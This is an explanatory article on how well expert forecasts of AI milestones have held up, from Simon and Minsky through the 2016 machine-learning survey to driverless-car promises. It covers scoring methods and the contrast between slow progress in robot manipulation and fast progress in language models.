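# Why AI forecasts expected too much of robots and too little of language models

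## What do these forecasts predict, and how are they scored?

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate when machines will be able to do tasks they cannot yet do. Experts have published such estimates since the 1950s, and since 2016 a series of surveys has collected them in a form precise enough to check. A common reading of the results is that experts expected too much of robots and too little of software that works with language. How accurate that reading is depends on what the experts predicted and how their forecasts are scored.

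In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when AI would manage each of 32 tasks (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). The 352 respondents gave AI an even chance of being able to fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee" within 5.6 years, by early 2022. They gave it an even chance of proving theorems fit for the top mathematics journals within 43.4 years, by late 2059.

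By the end of 2026 no robot had met the laundry standard. The closest attempt described in *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) was by a machine from the French startup Gobano Robotics, which worked an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry with a reported success rate of 99.5%. It folded only white towels and finished 68% as much work per hour as a human. AI did better in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof working with Anthropic's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it within a day.

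### Physical and cognitive milestones

A physical milestone is a task that a machine can complete only by moving matter, such as folding laundry. A cognitive milestone is a task whose whole output is information, such as a translation, an essay, a program or a proof. Moravec's paradox, one well-known explanation of the forecasts' record, relies on much the same division. It is the claim that computers can be given adult-level reasoning more easily than a one-year-old's perception and movement. Only three of the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey were physical (folding laundry, assembling any LEGO set, and beating the fastest human runners over five kilometres on two legs), so any conclusion about robots from that survey rests on very few questions.

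Some tasks are hard to assign to either group. Driving a truck is physical, but it only requires steering, accelerating and braking, and most of the difficulty is in seeing the road and guessing what other people will do. The video game StarCraft II is cognitive by the definition, since a player's output is a stream of commands, but the player must act continuously and with part of the map hidden, which is more like controlling a robot than writing an essay. Surgery needs both skilled hands and a good deal of judgement about what to cut. If AI manages one of these mixed tasks later than forecast, we cannot tell from the delay alone whether the physical part caused it.

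Physical tasks also divide into locomotion, which is moving the robot's own body, as in walking or running, and manipulation, which is changing objects by grasping, folding, inserting or assembling them. Robots have progressed much further in locomotion. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, against Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University, who reports the time in The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026), adds that no robot can yet reliably take a basket of washing from sorting to ironing. *Where autonomy works*, by the research group Epoch AI, finds a similar split in commercial use: robots already deliver food in several cities and carry goods around warehouses, while most tasks that involve handling or assembling objects remain in the laboratory. The complaint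 that robots are behind schedule therefore applies mostly to manipulation.

### Language models and robots

A language model is a large neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from billions of adjustable numbers rather than hand-written rules. Its developers train it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. It takes in text and produces text, which can include computer programs and proofs in Lean.

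A robot foundation model extends this approach to machines with bodies. Developers train one large neural network on varied data, then adapt it to many robot tasks or bodies. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, 2026) contrasts learning from data with classic control, in which engineers write down a mathematical model of the system and design a controller around it. Classic control works well in orderly surroundings, but engineers have to reprogram it when the job changes.

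The data for a robot foundation model can include text and images from the internet, video, and recordings of real robots at work. Some recordings come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. Developers also use simulation, but then they have to get a controller that learned in simulation to work on a real machine, a problem called sim-to-real transfer. Epoch AI reports that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks now starts from a pretrained model of this kind. The companies still have to tune the model on examples of the particular task to get their best results.

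An autonomous robot runs in a loop many times a second, whatever controller it uses. Cameras and joint sensors measure the scene, the controller chooses a small movement, the motors carry it out, and the sensors measure the changed scene. If a sleeve slips out of the gripper, the next pass starts from a worse position, and nobody can delete the slip the way one deletes a bad sentence. A falling shirt also keeps falling while a large network calculates the next movement, and Psiris and colleagues list slow computation among the main drawbacks of foundation models in robotics.

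### What a median forecast means

The dates 2022 and 2059 are median forecasts, the years by which the group gave a 50% chance that the milestone would have been reached. Each is based on answers from about 30 people, because each respondent saw only four of the 32 tasks. Some respondents gave the years by which they thought the milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. Others gave the probability that it would be reached within 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average crossed 50%.

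The decimal in "43.4 years" suggests more precision than the method can deliver. Asking for a probability instead of a year changes the answer, as AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) shows for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents asked when there would be a 50% chance of such machines gave a median of 40 years. Those asked for the probability at 40 years gave a median of 30%, although a consistent answer would have been 50%.

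A median also leaves out the spread around it, which matters a great deal here. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (2023), by the think tank Rethink Priorities, tabulates the simple medians from respondents who named years. For laundry folding, they were 2 years for a 10% chance, 5.5 for 50% and 10 for 90%. For theorem proving, they were 10, 50 and 90 years. By those figures, laundry folding had a 90% chance of being feasible by 2026, and theorem proving had a 10% chance. The mathematics result surprised people, but it was within the range that the typical respondent had allowed for.

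Forecasters overestimated an ability if they predicted it would arrive earlier than it did, and underestimated it if it arrived earlier than they predicted. Both words refer to the ability, not the wait. Readers often reverse them because someone who overestimates what machines can do underestimates how long it will take. Judged by the dates they gave in 2016, researchers overestimated laundry folding, which is nearly five years overdue, and underestimated mathematics, probably by decades.

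"Probably" is needed because the mathematics question required a machine to prove publishable theorems "routinely and autonomously" and to come up with the theorems as well. One proof of an old conjecture, found by a mathematician working with a model, does not settle whether machines can do this. A question added in the 2023 repeat of the survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), is a better match for such a proof. It asked about solving long-standing problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. The median forecast was 27 years.

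### Feasible is not the same as deployed

The surveys asked when it would be feasible for a robot to do laundry, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do it in under a year if it chose to. They did not ask whether a lab would choose to, or when people would be able to buy such a robot.

This definition is sensible but hard to score. A public success proves that a task is feasible, but without one we can conclude little, since perhaps nobody tried. Rethink Priorities dealt with this by allowing one extra year after each forecast date and counting only results that labs had made public. It says this rule probably misses some abilities that labs kept private.

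Deployment asks for other things: an acceptable price, safety around people, and a failure rate low enough that the customer does not need a minder for every machine. Epoch AI sorts robot tasks into five levels of readiness:

- early research stage
- significant limits in the lab
- validated in the lab
- pilot deployment
- production deployment

Handling packages on a conveyor belt is at the middle level. The company Figure showed a humanoid robot doing it in an uncut hour-long video, with about 95% accuracy and at roughly a quarter of a worker's speed. Epoch AI knew of no real-world use, however. Picking varied goods in a warehouse has reached production, with machines such as Amazon's Vulcan arm.

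Robots can also be deployed before they reach the milestone. Gobano's towel robot works at 68% of human pace, which is too slow to pass the survey's test. A laundry might still reasonably buy it because it can keep working after a human shift ends, but commercial success would not make the 2016 forecast right.

Respondents may not have kept feasibility and adoption apart either. In the 2023 survey, the date they gave for a 50% chance of automating every occupation was about 70 years later than the date for a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task, though the two describe nearly the same thing. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but one possibility they raise is that some people read the question about occupations as a question about adoption, despite the instruction not to.

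### The Brier score

Saying that a forecast was early or late ignores how confident the forecaster was. The Brier score takes confidence into account. For each event, take the stated probability *f*, subtract the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), and square the result. The score is the average over all *N* events:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*f* − *o*)²

Lower is better. As University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains, perfect foresight scores 0, complete error scores 1, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25, because every gap is 0.5 and its square is 0.25. (Brier's original 1950 version adds up the errors for both "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure. Scores from different sources are comparable only on the same scale.)

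The typical ten-year answers from 2016 make a small example. They gave laundry folding 90% and theorem proving 10%. Suppose a judge marks laundry as unmet and theorems as met:

| Milestone | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Prove publishable theorems | 0.1 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Average (Brier score) | | | 0.81 |

This score is more than three times worse than always answering 50%. If a stricter judge held to the words "routinely and autonomously" and marked the theorems as unmet, that gap would fall to 0.01 and the average to 0.41. That one ruling would halve the score without any change in the forecast, so a score's reliability depends on how outcomes are judged.

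### Ways to misread the record

The 0.81 also comes from two questions chosen in hindsight because the forecasts were wrong, which guarantees a bad score. When Rethink Priorities scored all 32 milestones in early 2023, the result was 0.21, somewhat better than always forecasting 50%. That makes it hard to argue that the researchers knew nothing, though it doesn't excuse the misses.

Treating a demonstration as a product is the opposite mistake, since it credits robots with abilities they lack. A home robot called Neo attempts laundry and other chores, but DeGeurin notes that a person in a virtual-reality headset may be controlling it. Even when there is no hidden operator, the robot in a video has often practised on the exact objects shown. The company Physical Intelligence filmed a robot unlocking a door with a key, but Epoch AI found no evidence that it could manage a different lock. Fung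 thinks it is better to ask whether the robot can handle an unfamiliar object, whether it can recover from its own mistakes, and how long it works before someone has to step in.

The last error is to count an unmet milestone as a failed forecast before the forecast date has passed. In the 2023 survey, the median forecast for a robot that could install the wiring in a new house was 17 years, or about 2040. No robot can do this in 2026, but the forecast implied as much, so this is not evidence against it.

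Forecasts whose dates haven't passed also bias the comparison. We can already show that a forecast for 2059 was too late, as with mathematics, but we can't yet show that one was too early. A forecast for 2022 can be shown wrong in either direction. The 2016 respondents gave laundry a near date and theorems a distant one, so part of the contrast between them comes from when we check. Tasks with similar dates make a fairer test. The same respondents expected LEGO assembly, telephone banking and simple Python programming all to become feasible in a little over eight years, so all three dates passed before the end of 2024.

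## What did earlier experts expect, from 1956 to the driverless car?

Researchers began predicting when machines would become intelligent soon after 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College introduced AI as a field. Most of the predicted dates have passed, so these forecasts are easier to score fairly than those from 2016. From the 1950s to the 1970s, the best-known forecasters overestimated thinking machines at least as badly as robots, whereas later forecasters are commonly thought to have expected too much of robots and too little of language models.

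### Simon, Minsky and the famous misses

In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that computers would reach three cognitive milestones within ten years. A computer would be the world's chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics took seriously. The first took forty years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The second, on a fairly generous reading, came true in 1996, when a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra.

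Muehlhauser (2016), working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tracked down the original texts of many early forecasts. He found two reasons for this optimism in histories of the field. Some researchers believed that the principles behind great chess were the principles behind all intelligent behaviour. Some also expected to find out within a few years how people think, and then to copy it.

Simon's most quoted forecast is that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Writers often date it to a 1965 book, but Muehlhauser places it in 1960, which makes it due in 1980. In the surrounding passage, Simon expected that even if machines could do everything, employers would divide work by comparative advantage, giving machines the tasks at which they were relatively most productive and leaving the rest to people. People would keep their greatest advantage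 in jobs that needed "flexible manipulation" of rough surroundings, such as some manual work and driving earth-moving equipment, and in some face-to-face services. Simon overestimated how soon machines would match people at both manual and office work, but he expected these manual skills to stay useful longer than most office skills.

Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The quotation is fair, and the forecast was clearly wrong. A more extreme forecast, attributed to him in a 1970 *Life* magazine article, is probably unreliable, and it is safer to leave it out of the record. The journalist Brad Darrach reported Minsky as promising, in three to eight years, a machine with average human intelligence that could read Shakespeare and grease a car. Minsky denied having said it and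 wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser gives other reasons for doubt. A researcher who had spent time with Darrach said that many quotations were imaginary or out of context. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described the Stanford robot Shakey, which could barely manage a straight corridor, as nearly ready to explore the Moon.

These few men were not typical of their field. Muehlhauser notes that the vast majority of early AI publications gave no timetable, and suggests that sceptics may have had less reason to write one. Some colleagues were openly unsure. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, writing in 1960, thought machines might need 15 years to outgrow their human partners, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, which applied specialists'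 rules to narrow problems such as configuring computer orders.

### What larger groups expected

The first large group forecast came from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) approached about 150 experts, of whom 82 answered. The experts sat on six panels covering subjects from automation to war, but never met. Each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart. Between rounds, Gordon and Helmer told panel members how far they agreed and why some dissented, and invited them to revise their answers. This procedure, the Delphi method, is meant to limit the influence of persuasive speakers and the pressure to agree with a majority.

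Gordon and Helmer ranked the predicted developments by median date and printed exact dates for only some of them, but these dates bracket the others. The science panel expected automatic translation between 1971 and 1975, and the automation panel expected a version with correct grammar between 1974 and 1979. For the year 2000, the combined forecast included both "menial robot services", meaning robots that would collect refuse, inspect sewers and work as household servants, and "high-IQ machines", meaning machines that could score above 150 on a standard IQ test. These two items are almost next to each other in the ranking, so the panelists saw little difference in difficulty between housework and an IQ test. Automated highways and car autopilots come slightly later.

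The first failure was in machine translation, where an American advisory committee found in 1966 that no translation of general scientific text was "in immediate prospect", and the government cancelled its funding. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) called the interpretation of language a graveyard of well-financed projects. He also reported that a Stanford robot could already assemble a car's water pump from two pieces, a gasket, and six screws, using mechanical feedback without vision. On this evidence, a forecaster in 1973 could reasonably have expected robots to advance faster than language programs.

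Michie did not think robotics was easy, however. People underrate it, Michie argued, because everyone is a "Grandmaster" at finding their way around and putting things together, after a lifetime of practice that they don't notice. An amateur chess player can see how much better a real grandmaster is, but nobody meets a human beginner at picking things up. (Hans Moravec later made this sort of argument famous.)

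Outside the laboratories, expectations for home robots varied. In the mid-1960s, Time's *The Futurists* described programmed robots that would wash the dishes, clean the windows and cut the grass by 2000. The novelist Isaac Asimov was more cautious in an August 1964 essay about the world of 2014, which The Dish's *No Flying Cars Yet* (2014) reprints in part. He wrote that robots would be "neither common nor very good" and that a clumsy, slow robot housemaid might be a prize exhibit at a world's fair. His forecast was close to what happened and more accurate than those of the experts.

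| Forecast | Kind | Expected by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess champion (Simon, 1957) | Cognitive | 1967 | 1997 |
| Any work a person can do (Simon, 1960) | Both | 1980 | Not by 2026 |
| AI "substantially solved" (Minsky, 1967) | Cognitive | About 1997 | Missed |
| Grammatical machine translation (Gordon and Helmer) | Cognitive | 1974–1979 | Decades late |
| IQ score above 150 (Gordon and Helmer) | Cognitive | 2000 | Missed |
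| Robot household servants (Gordon and Helmer) | Physical | 2000 | Not by 2026 |

Michie's article also reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, the earliest known survey of experts on human-level AI. By Muehlhauser's figures, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% after more than 50 years. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* instead reports that almost everyone expected it to take more than 20 years. The two summaries probably differ in how they count the people who chose exactly 20 years.

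The field did not believe success was imminent. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that the median answer in Michie's poll was 50 years, longer than in almost all later surveys, where it was usually 30 to 40. The poll offered only about five options, so some of those who chose 50 may have meant 35. When Grace wrote, events had disproved only about a quarter of the answers. The 50-year date passed in 2022 without human-level AI, so the share of answers that were too early is now nearer 60%. That is a poor result, but Simon's and Minsky's forecasts were much further off.

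### Frey and Osborne's bottlenecks

By 2013 the public debate had moved from thinking machines to jobs. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey and his Oxford colleague Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation, "perhaps over the next decade or two". Journalists repeated the number for years, usually without explaining how Frey and Osborne had reached it.

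Frey and Osborne began with 702 occupations in O*NET, a US government database that rates the skills each job requires. At a workshop they and other machine-learning researchers took 70 of these jobs and marked each as fully automatable or not, choosing only jobs about which they felt confident. They then picked nine O*NET ratings that measure three "engineering bottlenecks", the things they thought computers would find hardest:

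- **Perception and manipulation:** finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and work in cramped spaces or awkward positions.
- **Creative intelligence:** originality and knowledge of the fine arts.
- **Social intelligence:** social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others.

A statistical model learned how the nine ratings related to the 70 hand-made labels, then gave every occupation a probability of being automatable. High risk meant a probability above 70%. The estimate therefore extends the workshop's judgement about 70 jobs to the other 632. The model could correct that judgement only where it was inconsistent.

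Frey and Osborne were right to include manipulation among the bottlenecks. The other two have held up less well, because language models now write essays, programs and proofs. Frey and Osborne gave writers a 3.8% chance of being automatable, mathematicians 4.7% and developers of software applications 4.2%. They rated some cognitive jobs as highly exposed, including telemarketers at 99% and accountants at 94%, but they considered these jobs routine.

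The ratings for manual work are odder, given that the paper had named manipulation as a bottleneck. Restaurant cooks were rated at 96%, roofers at 90% and construction labourers at 88%. A likely reason is that O*NET rates dexterity on a scale built to compare people. As in Michie's point about grandmasters, such a scale hardly registers a skill that everybody has. A surgeon scores higher than a cook, but a robot struggles with things both of them do without thinking, like picking up a slippery onion.

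Frey and Osborne estimated the probability that a job could be automated, not that it would be, and their window of "a decade or two" from 2013 runs until 2033, so it is too early to call the 47% figure wrong. But their ranking can already be questioned, because there is now a good deal of evidence about taxi drivers, whom they put at 89%, and heavy lorry drivers, whom they put at 79%.

### What the car industry promised

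Companies spent tens of billions of dollars on driverless cars, more than has backed any other forecast about robots. Their executives publicly predicted when the cars would be ready, often with investors listening.

| Who and when | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people using driverless cars within five years | First public service in 2020 |
| Nissan, 2013 | Several affordable driverless models by 2020 | None |
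| John Zimmer, Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides driverless within five years; private car ownership in big US cities all but over by 2025 | Neither happened |
| Ford, 2016 | Ride-hailing cars without steering wheel or pedals in 2021 | None; the venture building them closed in 2022 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2016 | A Tesla driving itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Not by then |
| General Motors, 2017 | Driverless taxis at scale in dense cities in 2019 | Small service from 2022; disbanded in 2024 |

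The roboticist Rodney Brooks gives a longer list in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), with twenty forecasts that senior executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025 and, by Brooks's reckoning, none had come true. Brooks is a strict judge, but a lenient one would reach the same answer on most of these.

Waymo, which began as Google's driverless-car project, eventually opened rides with nobody in the driver's seat to the public, in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020 and throughout San Francisco in June 2024. By the spring of 2025 it was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week. That year it added Austin and Atlanta to its existing service in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Brooks reproduces an August 2025 estimate that Waymo had about 1,800 cars, 800 of them in San Francisco. The company planned to add Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio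 and Orlando in 2026. In the middle of that year, Brooks's *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* reported that Waymo had permission to run about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco alone. Brooks, a skeptic of the industry's promises, expected it to reach ten cities by the end of the year.

Waymo's safety record is good so far. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025) compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with human driving in the same places. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. But its expansion hasn't been smooth. In May 2026 Waymo pulled back from driving on freeways after several safety incidents, and on 4 July its cars contributed to hours of traffic jams in San Francisco as crowds gathered for the fireworks.

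Driverless taxis arrived roughly three to seven years later than the executives predicted, depending on the promise and on what counts as success. That is a smaller error than Simon's chess forecast, which was off by thirty years. The executives' forecasts of mass adoption were much further off, and Zimmer's prediction about car ownership isn't close to coming true.

### Why successful demonstrations came so early

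The delay is surprising if we look only at demonstrations. Brooks recalls a 1987 talk that showed a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich. In 2007 several driverless vehicles finished a course with other traffic in the Urban Challenge, a race run by the US defence research agency DARPA. In 2012 Brooks took a round trip on Highway 101 in one of Google's cars. The public could not hail one until 2020, and then only in a few suburbs.

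A demonstration mostly tests ordinary driving. A taxi service also has to handle situations that one car might meet once in several years but a fleet meets every day. Brooks describes one from November 2025. A delivery lorry was parked on a steep, narrow street with a nine-foot load sticking out from its side, and an empty Waymo coming downhill began to squeeze past. Brooks walked straight at the car to make it back up. He had to do this three times before it turned round, probably with help from a remote worker. A human driver would have seen what the lorry was doing and found another way.

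Engineers can deal with many such cases by letting the car ask a person for advice, but some rare events lead too many cars to ask at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. They got through more than 7,000 dark signals, but sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. The remote staff had kept up during smaller power cuts, but this time so many requests came in at once that they piled up, and stationary cars blocked junctions until the company paused the service.

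Rare events are also slow to measure. American drivers kill about one person per 100 million miles, so it takes an enormous distance to show whether a driverless car is safer than they are. Kalra and Paddock of RAND calculated that distance in *Driving to Safety* (2016). If cars cause deaths at a rate *r* per mile, the chance of seeing no deaths in *n* miles is about e^(−*rn*). We can be 95% confident that the true rate is below the human one if that chance is no more than 5% at the human rate, which requires *rn* to be about 3. With *r* at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, *n* is about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years. The 56.7 million miles in Waymo's study are therefore enough to compare injuries, which are much more common, but not enough to establish whether its cars cause fewer deaths.

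One bad event can also end a programme. In October 2023 a car from Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had just knocked into its path. Cruise was not open with regulators about what had happened. California suspended its permits, and General Motors closed the service in 2024. Waymo kept its permits and went on growing, so the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) was premature in treating the removal of robotaxis from San Francisco's streets as a victory for the sceptics.

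### How Brooks's own predictions scored

Brooks published a set of dated predictions on 1 January 2018, in answer to claims that, as Brooks (2022), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, recalled, truck-driving jobs were about to disappear. Most of them name a year before which something would not happen. Brooks has reviewed them every January since, and in mid-2026 closed several early. These are the main ones on driverless cars in the United States:

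| Prediction | Not before | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi service in one major city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Brooks counts it as correct |
| Taxi services in ten major cities | 2025 | Correct; Waymo had five in 2025 |
| Taxi services in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Brooks has already called it correct |
| A lane on a public freeway reserved for driverless cars | 2021 | Correct; no such lane exists |
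| Taxi service in one major city, with free choice of pick-up and drop-off | 2032 | Waymo offered something very like it by the end of 2024 |
| A major city bans human drivers from a sizeable area | 2027 (and by 2031) | No city has plans; Brooks thinks the 2031 half is in danger |
| Taxi service on every street in Greenwich Village, New York | 2035 | Open |

Brooks's predictions were much more accurate than the executives', partly because of their format. "Not before 2028" is correct if the event happens in 2028, in 2060 or never, so a forecaster can score well simply by being pessimistic. It can't be given a Brier score, because it has no probability attached. The few predictions that also gave a latest date were easier to get wrong, and the one about a ban on human drivers looks likely to fail.

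Brooks also judges the predictions, which affects the result in the row for 2032. The service in San Francisco arrived about eight years before the earliest date Brooks predicted. Brooks does not count this as a miss, because remote workers advise the cars and because Waymo chooses the pick-up point and rarely stops at Brooks's door. The objection about remote workers has some force. In 2018 companies were promising cars that needed no human help, and paying remote staff reduces the saving from not having a driver. But the staff do not drive the car; they give it instructions, such as to ignore a dead traffic light. Most passengers would say they had taken a driverless taxi, and by that standard Brooks underestimated the technology in this case.

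Brooks was right about cars but less reliable on the rest of AI. In his January 2024 scorecard, which the Los Angeles Times quotes, he warned that another "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding, might come soon, but it did not. In 2018 he had predicted that the next big idea in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023. He was pleased to have the date right but admits he had no idea it would be language models.

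## How did AI researchers' forecasts of 32 milestones turn out?

Unlike Brooks, the 352 researchers who answered the 2016 survey gave probabilities with their predictions. By December 2026, the median dates for 21 of the 32 milestones had passed. Overall, the respondents judged the pace of AI quite well. They expected AI to succeed at writing, programming and mathematics later than it did, and they expected success with laundry and LEGO too soon. But they also expected success at several video games too soon, and a robot outran the best human runners about two years before the date they gave.

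### How the 2016 survey worked

Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had papers at the 2015 NIPS and ICML machine-learning conferences. They contacted 1,634 people, and 21% replied. The invitation did not mention the survey's subject, so that people with strong views on AI's future would not be more likely to take part. Respondents had spent about two and a half fewer years in the field and had fewer citations than a sample of those who did not reply, but Grace and colleagues consider these differences small. Between 24 and 52 people answered the question about each milestone.

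Most machine-learning researchers are not roboticists, and the survey can't show whether roboticists would have made better forecasts about laundry or LEGO. Grace and colleagues do cite a 2017 survey on a much broader question, when machines will match people at everything. Roboticists gave a median of 2065 and other AI experts 2061. Grace and colleagues' own respondents said 2057, so the roboticists were only slightly more cautious.

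Grace (2017) reports that the forecasts depended on whether the survey asked people for years or for probabilities. The median respondent expected 28 of the 32 milestones within ten years under one form of the question, but only 16 under the other.

The curve that Grace and colleagues fitted to each person's three answers, before averaging, was a gamma distribution, whose shape depends on two numbers, *k* and *θ*. The probability that the milestone has arrived within *t* years is

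F(*t*) = (1/Γ(*k*)) ∫₀^(*t*/*θ*) *x*^(*k*−1) e^(−*x*) d*x*

where Γ(*k*) is a scaling factor that makes the curve level off at 100%. For each respondent they chose the *k* and *θ* that made the squared gaps between the curve and the three answers as small as possible. Every gamma curve gets to 100% in the end, so the method has no way to represent someone who thinks AI may never manage the task.

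### The forecasts and the outcomes

The survey had no designated judge or tests, so some outcomes are a matter of opinion. Rethink Priorities graded the whole list in February 2023, and the writer Scott Alexander did the same later that year in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The table uses their grades for the games and for abilities that had arrived by then, and later events for the rest. "Early" means that the ability arrived before the median date, and "late" means that it arrived after that date or is still missing.

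| Milestone | Median (years from mid-2016) | Implied date | Outcome by December 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new Angry Birds levels | 3 | Mid-2019 | Still unmet in 2023 | At least 3½ years late |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 | Early 2020 | Met in July 2019 | Half a year early |
| Fold laundry | 5.6 | Early 2022 | Unmet | Nearly 5 years late |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 6 | Mid-2022 | Still unmet in 2023 | Late |
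| Translate like an untrained bilingual | 8 | Mid-2024 | Probably met | Roughly on time |
| Write simple Python programs | 8.2 | Mid-2024 | Met in 2021 | 3 years early |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 8.4 | Late 2024 | Unmet | At least 2 years late |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 8.8 | Early 2025 | Disputed | Up to 5 years early |
| Write a good school history essay | 9.6 | Early 2026 | Met in 2023 | 3 years early |
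| Win a 5 km race on two legs | 11.8 | Spring 2028 | Met in substance, April 2026 | 2 years early |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 33 | Mid-2049 | Open | Not yet due |
| Match the best Putnam contestants | 33.8 | Early 2050 | Met by 2026 | At least 23 years early |
| Prove publishable theorems | 43.4 | Late 2059 | Largely met in 2026 | About 33 years early |

Several rows depend on the exact wording of the question. In the laundry question, the robot must fold as neatly and as fast as a shop worker, so one that folds neatly but slowly fails. Alexander's list shortens this to folding laundry "as well as the best humans", which sets a higher standard of skill but leaves out speed. The LEGO robot must use "non-specialized robotics hardware", which rules out a machine built to handle bricks. It must also be able to build any set from the instructions, so a video of one finished model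 would prove little.

The translation milestone only required AI to translate as well as "a human who is fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation". Both graders still marked it unmet in 2023. Rethink Priorities' evidence was weak and came partly from three bilingual friends who thought they could translate web pages better than AI did. Language models have improved a great deal since then, but without an agreed test, nobody can say exactly when they met the standard.

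The Putnam is an annual mathematics contest for undergraduates in North America, and its problems have known solutions. Systems that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis can handle such problems, so 2026 is the latest reasonable date for this milestone, and the true date is probably earlier. The bestseller milestone requires only a story "good enough" to make the list, so AI could meet it with an unpublished book, without outsiders knowing.

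The sources disagree most about the Atari milestone. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) counts it as met in March 2020, when the AI company DeepMind published Agent57, a program that beat the human benchmark on Atari games. Rethink Priorities and Alexander both mark it unmet, probably because the question covers "all" Atari games and the benchmark covers only a standard selection.

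### Why the same answers give different dates

Alexander's dates differ from those in the table because he used only the respondents who had named years and took the simple median of their 50% answers. This changes some of the verdicts. The simple median for the school essay was seven years, or 2023, so Alexander calls the forecast exactly right. By the averaged curves, it was three years too late. For the five-kilometre race, the simple median was 2026, the year a robot ran fast enough to win it, while the averaged curves give 2028. For LEGO, the simple median was 2026 instead of late 2024, so the milestone is only just overdue rather than clearly overdue.

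Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 answers by taking the median *k* and the median *θ* across respondents, which gives one curve for the whole group. They chose this method because it is less sensitive to extreme answers and there is some evidence that it forecasts better. It puts the Atari milestone in late 2033, more than eight years later than the published figure from the same answers. Because the choice of method can move a forecast this much, an error of a year or two in either direction doesn't mean much. The errors for laundry and mathematics are large enough to remain whichever of these methods is used.

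### Did a robot win the five-kilometre race?

The survey asked when a two-legged robot would "beat the fastest human runners in a 5 kilometer race through city streets". The best evidence comes from a longer race, the humanoid half-marathon in Beijing on 19 April 2026. A robot made by Honor, a Chinese smartphone company, won it in 50 minutes 26 seconds, according to the Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). At that pace, five kilometres would take 11 minutes 57 seconds, which is faster than the men's road record of 12:49, set by Berihu Aregawi in 2021.

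The robot thus ran four consecutive five-kilometre stretches, each 52 seconds faster than the human record for that distance. It beat the human half-marathon record of 57:20 by almost seven minutes, and it steered itself. Another Honor robot, under remote control, finished first in 48:19, but the organisers multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). That raised its time to about 57:59, so the self-steering robot won the title.

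The race ran through the streets of a Beijing business district, over more than ten types of terrain according to the Beijing government's *Who is Winner?* (2026). But its distance differed from the one in the question, and the robots did not race the fastest people in the world. The running magazine iRunFar (2026) describes the human and robot courses as parallel but equal, so the robots' times are compared with records set elsewhere. One robot fell at the start and another hit a barrier, but a milestone counts as feasible if a single system can do it, so other robots' failures don't affect the score.

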